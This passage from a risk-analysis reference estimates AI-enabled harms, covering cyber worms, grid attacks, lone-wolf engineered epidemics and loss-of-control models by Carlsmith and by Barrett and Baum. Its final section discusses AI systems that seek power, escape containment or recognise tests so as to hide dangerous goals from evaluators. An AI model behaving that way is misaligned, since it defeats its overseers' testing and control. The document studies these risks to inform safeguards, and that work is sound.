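Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cyber security experts and superforecasters, people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments. The same formula gives a 38% chance of an attack each year using the experts' median answers, and 26% using the superforecasters'. Most of the gap between the experts and the GovAI researchers comes from their estimates of the chance that one of the most capable states would be willing to launch such an attack. The median expert put this at 35%, and the researchers put it at 3%. Replacing 35% with 3% lowers the experts' total to 11%. Only four experts answered that round of questions, so the 35% deserves little weight.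 The researchers' 3% also rests on thin evidence, mainly that Russia has launched such an attack once and suffered damage from it.

For the case with AI, Halstead and Righetti assume that a study finds AI enables 25% of professional hackers working alone to develop elite exploits within three months. They also assume that the AI has no safeguards and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. They conclude the expected damage from the first attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

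An invented example shows what drives an increase of that size. Suppose AI raises the chance of developing an exploit to 25% for lone professionals, 50% for teams of ten and 75% for states such as North Korea, and changes nothing else in the table. The chance of an attack rises from 4.2% to 8%, which adds about $1.5 billion a year in expected damage at $39 billion per attack. Once many people can develop the exploit, the rest of the work becomes the main obstacle. If AI also raises lone professionals' chance of doing that work from 8% to 50%, the chance of an attack reaches 16% and the total increase in expected damage is about $4.7 billion a year.

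The formula treats everyone in a class as equally capable, a weakness that matters most in this case. It takes 25% to mean a one-in-four chance that all lone professionals can develop the exploit, but AI would probably enable some of them and not others. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, and a willingness close to 100% could mean that five or five hundred of them are willing. Suppose 2% of them could build a complete worm. The chance that at least one willing hacker is able to is about 10% if five are willing, and it is almost certain if five hundred are, but the formula gives about 2% in both cases. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Adding that term could raise their estimate considerably.

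Correcting other omissions would also raise the estimate. The model covers only the first major attack and leaves out worms that spread without an elite exploit. It also uses the same damage figure with and without AI, although AI could help attackers avoid mistakes like WannaCry's. However, the model also leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, and including that would lower the estimate. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain at first, in the weeks or months before users install fixes, but they consider the longer-term effect unclear.

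### What the survey adds

The survey also asked directly for the total risk, the approach SaferAI's critic prefers. Under the same assumptions about AI, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Those totals are much larger than the model's, partly because respondents counted every attack in the year, while the model includes only the first. The two methods agree better on direction and rough scale than on amounts, and a survey of 17 to 21 people can't support much more than that. Respondents couldn't discuss their answers with one another, and some of the experts had already commented on drafts of the report.

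The tripling is also conditional on the AI being freely available without safeguards. If the chance of a $10 billion worm is 5% without such an AI and 15% with it, and there is a 40% chance that someone releases one, the overall chance is 9%. The median expert expected AI to reach the required ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would already qualify. But no such model had been released when they wrote, so the absence of a major worm in 2026 wouldn't show that the conditional forecast was wrong.

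Respondents also compared two alternatives to releasing the AI openly. A developer could keep the model on its own servers with safeguards, or give trusted defenders four months with it before an open release. The median respondent in each group thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be long enough, and several expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

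### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

A worm needs one exploit that works on millions of similar computers, but attackers who want to keep a large part of a country without electricity have to disrupt many different sites and keep them from recovering. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, also from July 2026, starts from a loss of $100 billion and estimates that attackers would have to leave about 100 million people without power for a week to cause it. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid.

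A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, so the estimate implies a cost of about $140 per person per day. The largest recorded attack caused about 70,000 person-days of disruption, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours. No one can sensibly extrapolate the frequency of an event 10,000 times larger from attacks of that size.

GovAI looked at two ways an attack might cause $100 billion in harm. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then prevent recovery. Neither has a single narrow technical bottleneck like the elite exploit. The main constraint appears to be the organisation needed to use many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

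An attack's chance of succeeding at every target can fall quickly as the number of targets grows. If a team has a 90% chance of success at each of 50 sites, and the results are independent, it has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at all 50. A real attack's chance of success could be much higher, because it might not need every site and sites that share equipment could fail together. Even so, an AI that greatly improved one skill would leave most of the work of an attack undone.

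Stuxnet was a worm that the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of $3 million to $20 million for developing the software and $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole operation, which included spying and building replica centrifuges for testing. By these estimates, software was at most about 2% of the cost. AI might now help with some of the rest, but a test of hacking ability wouldn't measure that.

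GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically to prevent it. An AI that enabled less skilled groups to carry out such an attack would have to be so capable that it would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so a developer that waited for this threshold would act too late. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. The prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside wartime, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

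GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack seems qualitatively easier and may provide a more useful threshold. At the same cost per person-day, such an attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week. That is still about 1,000 times the largest recorded disruption, so the lower threshold doesn't solve the shortage of data. Its advantage is that AI could make a difference to an attack of this size before AI becomes dangerous in every other way.

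States may also be more willing to attempt smaller attacks. In SaferAI's scenario for large infrastructure, the attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing so much damage that retaliation becomes certain. If real attackers reason the same way, they are less likely to act as the intended damage rises, and an analyst needs separate estimates of their willingness to carry out a $10 billion attack and a $100 billion one.

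According to Halstead and Righetti, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. A repeat of the NotPetya attack would cause losses well above the first threshold and far below the second.

### Applying the five tests

| Test | Ransomware against smaller companies | Data-destroying worm | $100 billion grid attack |
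|---|---|---|---|
| Observable loss event | Yes, though victims may hide it | Yes, though its cost is disputable | Yes |
| A unit for every term | Yes | Mostly; capability is ambiguous | Yes for the harm; capacity to organise has no unit |
| Evidence or a bound | Records for some terms, judgement for uplift | Two attacks, exploit prices and a small survey | No attack of remotely similar size |
| Dependence between terms | Partly covered by benchmark scores | Largely ignored | Described only in words |
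| Stable enough for a decision | Yes, for comparing some defences | Yes, for deciding whether to test AI models | Yes, for rejecting it as a trigger |

Ransomware does best of SaferAI's scenarios, and the others vary. Espionage probably fails the first test, because the victim may never discover the theft and observers would struggle to agree on what a stolen secret was worth. Rankings of the nine scenarios by uplift are also shaky, since eight of them depend on experts simulated by a language model, and using a different model might well change the order.

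The worm model's biggest problem is that it multiplies the chance of an attack by a single damage figure, even though the two are linked. States account for nearly all of the baseline risk, and they usually have reasons to limit the damage. AI would add lone attackers, some of whom would want to cause as much destruction as possible. Attacks could therefore become more damaging on average as well as more likely, and the model would understate the increase in risk if it kept the same damage figure.

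Even so, the worm estimate is good enough to justify testing new AI models for the ability to develop elite exploits. Testing costs far less than the extra damage, whether that is $1 billion or $10 billion a year. The estimate isn't enough to judge whether defenders need more than four months of early access, because that depends on how quickly they would find and fix flaws, which the model doesn't include.

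The grid scenario fails the test for evidence, and any yearly probability would be close to a guess. GovAI's argument against using the scenario as a trigger doesn't depend on that probability. It requires only that less skilled attackers would need an AI that was already more dangerous in other ways, and that fear of retaliation restrains the states that could attack without AI's help. A $10 billion threshold is harder to justify without numbers, because someone would have to show that AI could make an attack of that size possible for people willing to carry it out.

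## Engineered epidemics: a six-term model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the yearly risk that a "lone wolf" would build a virus and start an epidemic with it, a catastrophe that has never happened. Its model starts with the number of people who might attempt this and ends with the number who would die. The model is earlier than the worm model and, unlike it, has a separate term for the number of attackers.

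A lone wolf here means one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. The loss event is an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Because the model leaves out states and larger groups, Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

### The six terms

Multiplying the six terms gives deaths per year. The last column shows how much evidence Righetti thinks is available for each.

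| Term | Meaning | FAIR counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors (A) | People with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment | Part of threat event frequency | High |
| Laboratory success (L) | Chance that such a person could build a known virus in a laboratory | Part of susceptibility | Low |
| Operational success (O) | Chance that someone who could do it in a laboratory could also do it in secret | Part of susceptibility | Medium |
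| Radicalisation (R) | Chance that a person tries in a given year | Part of threat event frequency | Low |
| Escalation (E) | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Part of susceptibility | Low |
| Damages (D) | Deaths in an epidemic that gets that far | Loss magnitude | High |

In FAIR terms, A × R is the threat event frequency, L × O × E is the susceptibility and D is the loss magnitude. Righetti multiplies in a different order, first estimating how many people could carry out an attack and then how many of those would want to. The product is the same, but the FAIR order also gives the frequency of attempts, which an analyst can check. If the radicalisation rates also apply to people who would fail, the model implies about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of which would fail.

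That number is hard to check against public records because databases often miss plots that police foiled or the plotters abandoned. Public sources show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

The evidence behind the other terms varies a lot. The number of actors is scaled up to the world from American data on degrees and wealth. The damages are based on past natural pandemics. Escalation is the product of three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%), or 16%, rounded to about 20%. Righetti withheld some of the reasoning behind the escalation estimate as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't fully check it.

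Success in the laboratory depends on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti used case studies, surveys, and data on diets and gym memberships to estimate that 32% of attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. An AI system that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore help few attackers.

### Rebuilding the estimate

The main AI scenario assumes that future systems pass two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can build a virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, judges appointed by the US national security community rate attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. The scenario includes no new safeguards.

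Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

The table below gives the central values behind these results. Where AI changes a value, the second figure is the one with AI. The third and last rows are calculated from the others.

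| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| People who could succeed (A × L × O) | 20,000 → 40,000 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
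| Chance of a release in a year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 4.4% | 0.07% → 1.3% |

The bottom row adds up to about 0.87% without AI and 6.9% with it. Multiplying by the 20% chance of escalation gives 0.17% and 1.4%, reasonably close to the published 0.15% and 1.0%.

The report defines the operational term as a success rate, but its tables label the same percentages as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". Treating them as success rates gives 152,000 people able to carry out an attack without AI, which is closer to the published 89,000 than the roughly 278,000 implied by the tables' label. The report also gives the percentage for the two less expert groups as 33% in one table and 26% in others, though this hardly changes the total.

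The gap is bigger for deaths. The report lists 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Multiplying that by the number of epidemics expected each year gives 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it, more than double the published figures. The results differ because 2.5 million is a mean, while the published totals are medians from a simulation. Deaths per epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million. If that range is lognormal, its median is 1 million, which gives 1,700 and 14,000 deaths a year.

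The published "expected deaths" are therefore not means, although the name implies they are. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. A regulator comparing this risk with others should use the means.

In the published results, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The table shows that the PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI, whereas STEM graduates account for more than 60% with it.

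Operational success doesn't change, even though the AI in the scenario is good at planning attacks, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI helps with planning, but the people who get through the laboratory stage only with its help are less able than those who would have got through without it.

The assumed increase in willingness matters much more. Righetti doubles the radicalisation rate for the two less expert groups because more people might try if they knew AI would help. Without that assumption, the rebuilt estimate would rise from 0.17% to 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Nearly half of the increase comes from an assumed change in motivation that neither of the two AI tests would measure.

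### Which terms drive the range

The next table varies one term of the model at a time, from the low end of Righetti's 90% range to the high end. The other terms stay at the values that gave 1,700 deaths a year without AI.

| What varies | Deaths per year | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 900 to 3,500 | 4 |
| Number of actors | 600 to 4,300 | 7 |
| People who could succeed (A, L and O together) | 450 to 7,900 | 18 |
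| Radicalisation, in all groups at once | 200 to 20,000 | 100 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 170 to 17,000 | 100 |

Motivation and the size of the epidemic are the dominant terms. Historians have centuries of data on pandemics, but almost nobody has data on how many people want to start one. Righetti expects the estimate of motivation to be harder to improve through research, except perhaps for governments with secret intelligence.

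Varying one term at a time misses the effect of changing several together. In Righetti's simulations, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to about 10% left the total below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their radicalisation rate, to one per million, left it below 33,000. Making both changes raised it above 100,000, because many more people were both able and willing to attack.

In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The number of people able to attack stays the same, but the probability of escalation rises to 30% and the mean death toll to 10 million. The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, while the published death toll rises to 52,000 a year.

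### What other forecasters thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in early 2025. They read a draft of the reasoning, gave their own range for each term and then made an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's result. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's.

| | Chance of an epidemic in a year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
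| The 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |

This support is weaker than it looks because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own, and some individuals' ranges for the same term didn't overlap. The medians can also look odd together because each was taken separately. For example, among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

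The larger survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gathered forecasts from people who hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. The median expert's 0.3% baseline is double Righetti's, but the survey used a higher death threshold and counted any human-caused epidemic, not only those started by lone attackers.

The experts forecast the rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments. Most of those surveyed expected this to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, this result should have raised the experts' forecast to 1.5% immediately. But they might instead have concluded that the test was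 easier than they had thought, or less relevant to real attacks.

Another reason to doubt the 1.5% is that the median expert in the survey put the risk at only 1.25% for AI that enabled half of all non-experts to build a live virus. A good score on a written test seems no more alarming than that, unless the experts took the score to mean that AI would also help trained scientists.

The same survey asked about safeguards. With AI that helped half of non-experts, the estimated risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept their best models off the open internet and protected them against misuse, and if the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase over the baseline. The first condition is demanding because it requires that nobody release a comparable model for download.

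### What the trials of novices add

Researchers can test the laboratory term more directly than the others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the work of building a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

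Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. A rough 95% interval runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so a 10-point improvement on these tasks is unlikely. However, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected.

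Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.3, with a range of 0.7 to 2.4. In the model, multiplying laboratory success by 1.3 for STEM graduates and other people raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.19%, and multiplying it by 2.4 raises the chance to about 0.24%. The effect is small partly because the trial didn't test PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk.

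The trial also gives a reason to reconsider the 1% success rate that Righetti assumed for STEM graduates without AI. Substituting the trial's 6.6% would more than double the baseline risk, to 0.4%, but would probably overstate it. The organisers provided a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and paid participants by the hour, and 84% of participants attended nearly every session. Few lone attackers would have those advantages.

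Results for tasks done on a computer look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. It would be a mistake to multiply laboratory success by four on this evidence, because answering questions about an experiment is only part of carrying it out.

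The trial surprised most forecasters, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecast among 77 people was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. Among the forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

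Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their risk estimates would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Similarly, in the six-term model, multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone except the PhDs multiplies the total by 2.2. This is only a loose check because the forecasters were judging a broader event, but it suggests that they too thought much of the risk came from sources other than novices.

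All this evidence concerns models that are now well out of date. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR recommends a new trial every six months and warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do, since participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

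*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later reanalysis of the trial by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that newer models would help more. It draws on participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. At one stage, only 29 people with AI used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Many of the others had failed before manual skill could matter, often after bad advice from the AI. 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

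If better advice gave everyone a workable plan, success at that stage could rise considerably. The figure of 12 in 29 is probably too high, though, because people who found a good plan despite bad advice may have been more capable than the rest. The reanalysis can't replace a new trial, but it is a good reason not to use the 2025 result in a model of today's risk.

Evidence on motivation is much harder to use. *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes five cases, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, of researchers using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". An analyst can't turn these cases into a yearly rate of attempts, because nobody knows whether the researchers intended to build weapons, how many similar users went unnoticed or how many would have done the same work without AI. Some of the research also had military links, which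 would put it outside a model of lone attackers.

### Is the evidence too thin?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular concern goes beyond what the science supports. The paper describes early studies as small, speculative or poorly documented. One study that reported worrying results had no comparison group using the internet alone. Two studies with such a group found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and a third reported only "minor uplift". All of them tested access to information or planning, which are early steps in a long chain. The paper calls for analysis of the whole chain instead.

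Righetti's model has the structure they asked for, but most of their complaint about evidence still applies. The trial of novices improved only one of the six terms. Radicalisation and escalation still rest largely on judgement. A reader who thinks the radicalisation rates are ten times too high can divide the whole estimate by ten without contradicting any published data.

The critics' argument is weaker when they infer a lack of risk from a lack of significant results, because a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling will usually miss one. Their review also covered only models from 2024 and earlier, so its conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk is weak evidence about models two years newer.

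A more basic disagreement concerns "tacit knowledge", the practical skill acquired by working in a laboratory. Critics treat the lack of it as a formidable barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial provides some support for both views. More than 90% of novices failed to complete the core tasks, but nine completed them in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without AI.

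The two positions differ less for a risk estimate than they seem to. A barrier that stops 95% of novices is hard for any one person to pass, but out of 20 million STEM graduates, a million could still get past it. The estimate then depends on how many of them would try.

### Applying the five tests

The scenario mostly passes the test for an observable loss event. Observers could agree that an epidemic had killed more than 10,000 people, but they might never agree that a lone attacker had started it. Tabarrok notes that a laboratory origin for COVID-19 remains plausible but unproven. To score the forecast, an analyst might have to count epidemics of any human origin, as the larger survey did.

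Every term has a clear unit except operational success, whose label is confusing. The data on actors and damages are good, but the evidence on laboratory success comes from a dated trial, and there is very little evidence on motivation.

The model only partly accounts for dependence between its terms. Righetti gives more skilled groups a higher radicalisation rate and raises the rate for the other two when AI helps them, but doesn't link the two terms formally. The damages term is the same for all three groups, although a trained biologist might cause a deadlier epidemic than a novice.

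In the main scenario, escalation and damages are the same with and without AI, so they cancel out of the comparison. If epidemics killed a tenth as many people, AI would still raise the risk about sevenfold. The increase does depend on which groups are most willing to attack. It is eightfold in the rebuilt model, but falls to about threefold if PhDs are ten times as willing as Righetti assumed and rises to about eighteenfold if they are a tenth as willing.

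The same cancellation helps in comparing safeguards. In the rebuilt model, the yearly risk is 1.4% once AI reaches the level in the main scenario. Screening that halved everyone's operational success would cut the risk to 0.7%. Restrictions that kept half of potential attackers from using AI would cut it to nearly 0.8%, because those people could still attack without AI. Screening therefore reduces the risk slightly more, however deadly the epidemic would be.

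Whether the estimated harm reaches an absolute threshold, however, depends on the assumptions. Using a US government value of about $8.75 million per life, Righetti converts the extra 12,000 deaths a year to roughly $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI considers harm severe. Valuing a life at $5 million would reduce that to $60 billion, while using means instead of medians would raise it to more than $400 billion.

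## Loss of control: when the AI system is the threat

In the model of engineered epidemics, one of the hardest terms to estimate was how many people would want to start one. In a loss-of-control scenario, the analyst has to estimate whether an AI system would want to cause a catastrophe, and even its developer may not know. Two published models show how far the usual terms apply to such scenarios. One gives a probability for every step but has few units, and the other is a detailed fault tree with no probabilities.

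### An argument in six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced (better than the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy), planning (able to make plans) and strategically aware (able to understand what they would gain from power over people). Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with a flawed goal might try to gain it.

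The probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
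| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, together causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically worsens the future humanity could realistically have | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the individual premises.

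The result is very sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and said the premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market.

He also invited readers to substitute their own forecast of AI progress. Someone who thinks the past five years have made the first premise almost certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9% if the other figures stay the same.

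### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, analysed a narrower story. Someone builds a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. It improves until it is a superintelligence, significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. It then causes a major global catastrophe. Their fault tree requires six conditions, joined by AND:

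- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Lower branches break some of these down further. Barrett and Baum also attached possible safeguards, such as review boards for risky research, to the events each might influence. This shows where each safeguard would act, which a list of premises doesn't show.

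They left out probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have required much more research. In two places they also didn't know whether the gate should be AND or OR, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI. It is unclear whether one working measure would be enough or the AI would need all four.

The choice of gate can matter far more than the failure probabilities assigned to the measures. Suppose each of the four measures has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a 0.16% chance. If all four must work, the chance that safety fails is 59%, about 370 times higher. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. At even odds, the chance that safety fails is about 30%, but this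 figure reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the gate more than any knowledge of the measures.

### Matching the models to the terms

Neither model uses FAIR, but some of the parts roughly correspond.

| Term | Carlsmith | Barrett and Baum | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage: 14% by 2070 | Someone creates a seed AI | A number of attempts per year |
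| Susceptibility | The damage grows into a permanent loss of human power: 40% | Containment fails and nothing deters the AI | Past attempts to learn from |
| Loss magnitude | An existential catastrophe: 95% | A "major global catastrophe", left undefined | A unit |
| Pathway | Six premises in order | A fault tree with some uncertain gates | Agreement on the steps |

Even the rows with entries fit poorly. In Carlsmith's argument, an attempt counts only once AI systems have caused $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He also expects smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money before people stop them. An analyst might eventually be able to count those attempts, but the premises don't include them. In Barrett and Baum's tree, creating a seed AI isn't an attempt to cause harm, and the threat actor doesn't exist until people have completed part of the pathway.

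Permanent disempowerment can happen only once, so the estimate covers a whole period and may not show how the risk is distributed over time. Spread evenly from 2021 to 2070, a 5% chance is about 0.1% a year. If the whole risk falls within one decade, it is about 0.5% a year in that decade and zero in the others. The uneven pattern fits the argument better, since there is little risk before APS systems exist.

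### A threat actor with unknown intentions

The epidemic model could treat willing attackers as a small fraction of a large population. Suppose 1,000 people are able to carry out an attack, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of wanting to. There is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the number who do will probably be small.

Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a 0.1% chance that training gave the model a harmful goal. If one copy has the goal, they all do. The expected number of willing attackers is one in both cases, so multiplying averages would give the same result for both. But a thousand attackers acting together could overwhelm defenders prepared for one or two.

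Real systems may fall in between, because a model might misbehave only on certain inputs. An analyst would then need to know how often those inputs occur and what the model does in response.

Testing is the obvious way to learn about a model's goals, but the value of a clean result depends on whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument in slightly different terms, lists as a precondition that some AI systems can distinguish training from use.

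Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous goal. If the tests would reveal such a goal 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.3%. If the tests would reveal it only 10% of the time because the model can recognise them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because whatever concealed the goal in one test would probably conceal it in the others.

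An AI system can behave differently when it is being tested, a problem reactor engineers didn't face when inspecting valves. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance. AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, and their reasoning is hard to inspect.

### A loss with nothing to compare it to

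Carlsmith compares his $1 trillion threshold with estimates of about $770 billion for the cost of the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. But there is no comparable figure for a permanent loss of human power, and the two models differ on whether it counts as a loss.

Barrett and Baum assume for their analysis that a superintelligence able to dominate humanity is a catastrophe only if it goes on to do something terrible. Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that unintended, permanent disempowerment is itself a catastrophe. If an AI took control and treated people well, that would not be a loss event in Barrett and Baum's model, but it probably would be in Carlsmith's.

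After choosing a unit, an analyst must still decide how large the loss is. Suppose the analyst counts loss of control as 8 billion deaths, although people could lose power and survive. Even a 1% probability, the low end of Carlsmith's range, would mean 80 million expected deaths. The scenario would outrank the published epidemic estimates largely because of the size assigned to it. Comparing two safeguards is easier because the size of the loss usually cancels out, as it did in the epidemic model.

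### Do long chains make catastrophe look too unlikely?

A common criticism of estimates like this is that the answer depends too much on the number of premises. Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage and put his overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method would have put his chance at 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

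Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such forecasts:

- People don't condition each stage on success at the earlier ones, or they change their minds too little when they try to.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages pushes the product towards zero.

The calculation of dependent steps earlier in this reference shows how large the first error can be.

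In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applied the criticism to the six premises. He observed that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. His own estimate of the risk was 77%.

Defenders of the method reply that some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example was winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The analyst has to work out how many separate steps an event has, and Carlsmith thought three was close to the minimum for an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for the revival of frozen bodies an egregious example. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step properly and had found only one likely route, and he wanted more examples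 before anyone called the approach a fallacy.

Kaufman has a point, because one surprising election can't show that a method is biased. A forecaster who gives many events a 2% chance should expect some of them to happen.

The shorter versions of the argument offer a limited check. With three premises, Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of 4.6%, which is close to his six-premise answer and well below 12.5%. But he had tried to keep the versions consistent, so the match is weak evidence of what he would have answered if he had seen only one. Soares's quick estimates fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. He had predicted a drop, but this one is small compared with the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's.

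Their three-premise answers also show where that gap comes from:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 10% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% |

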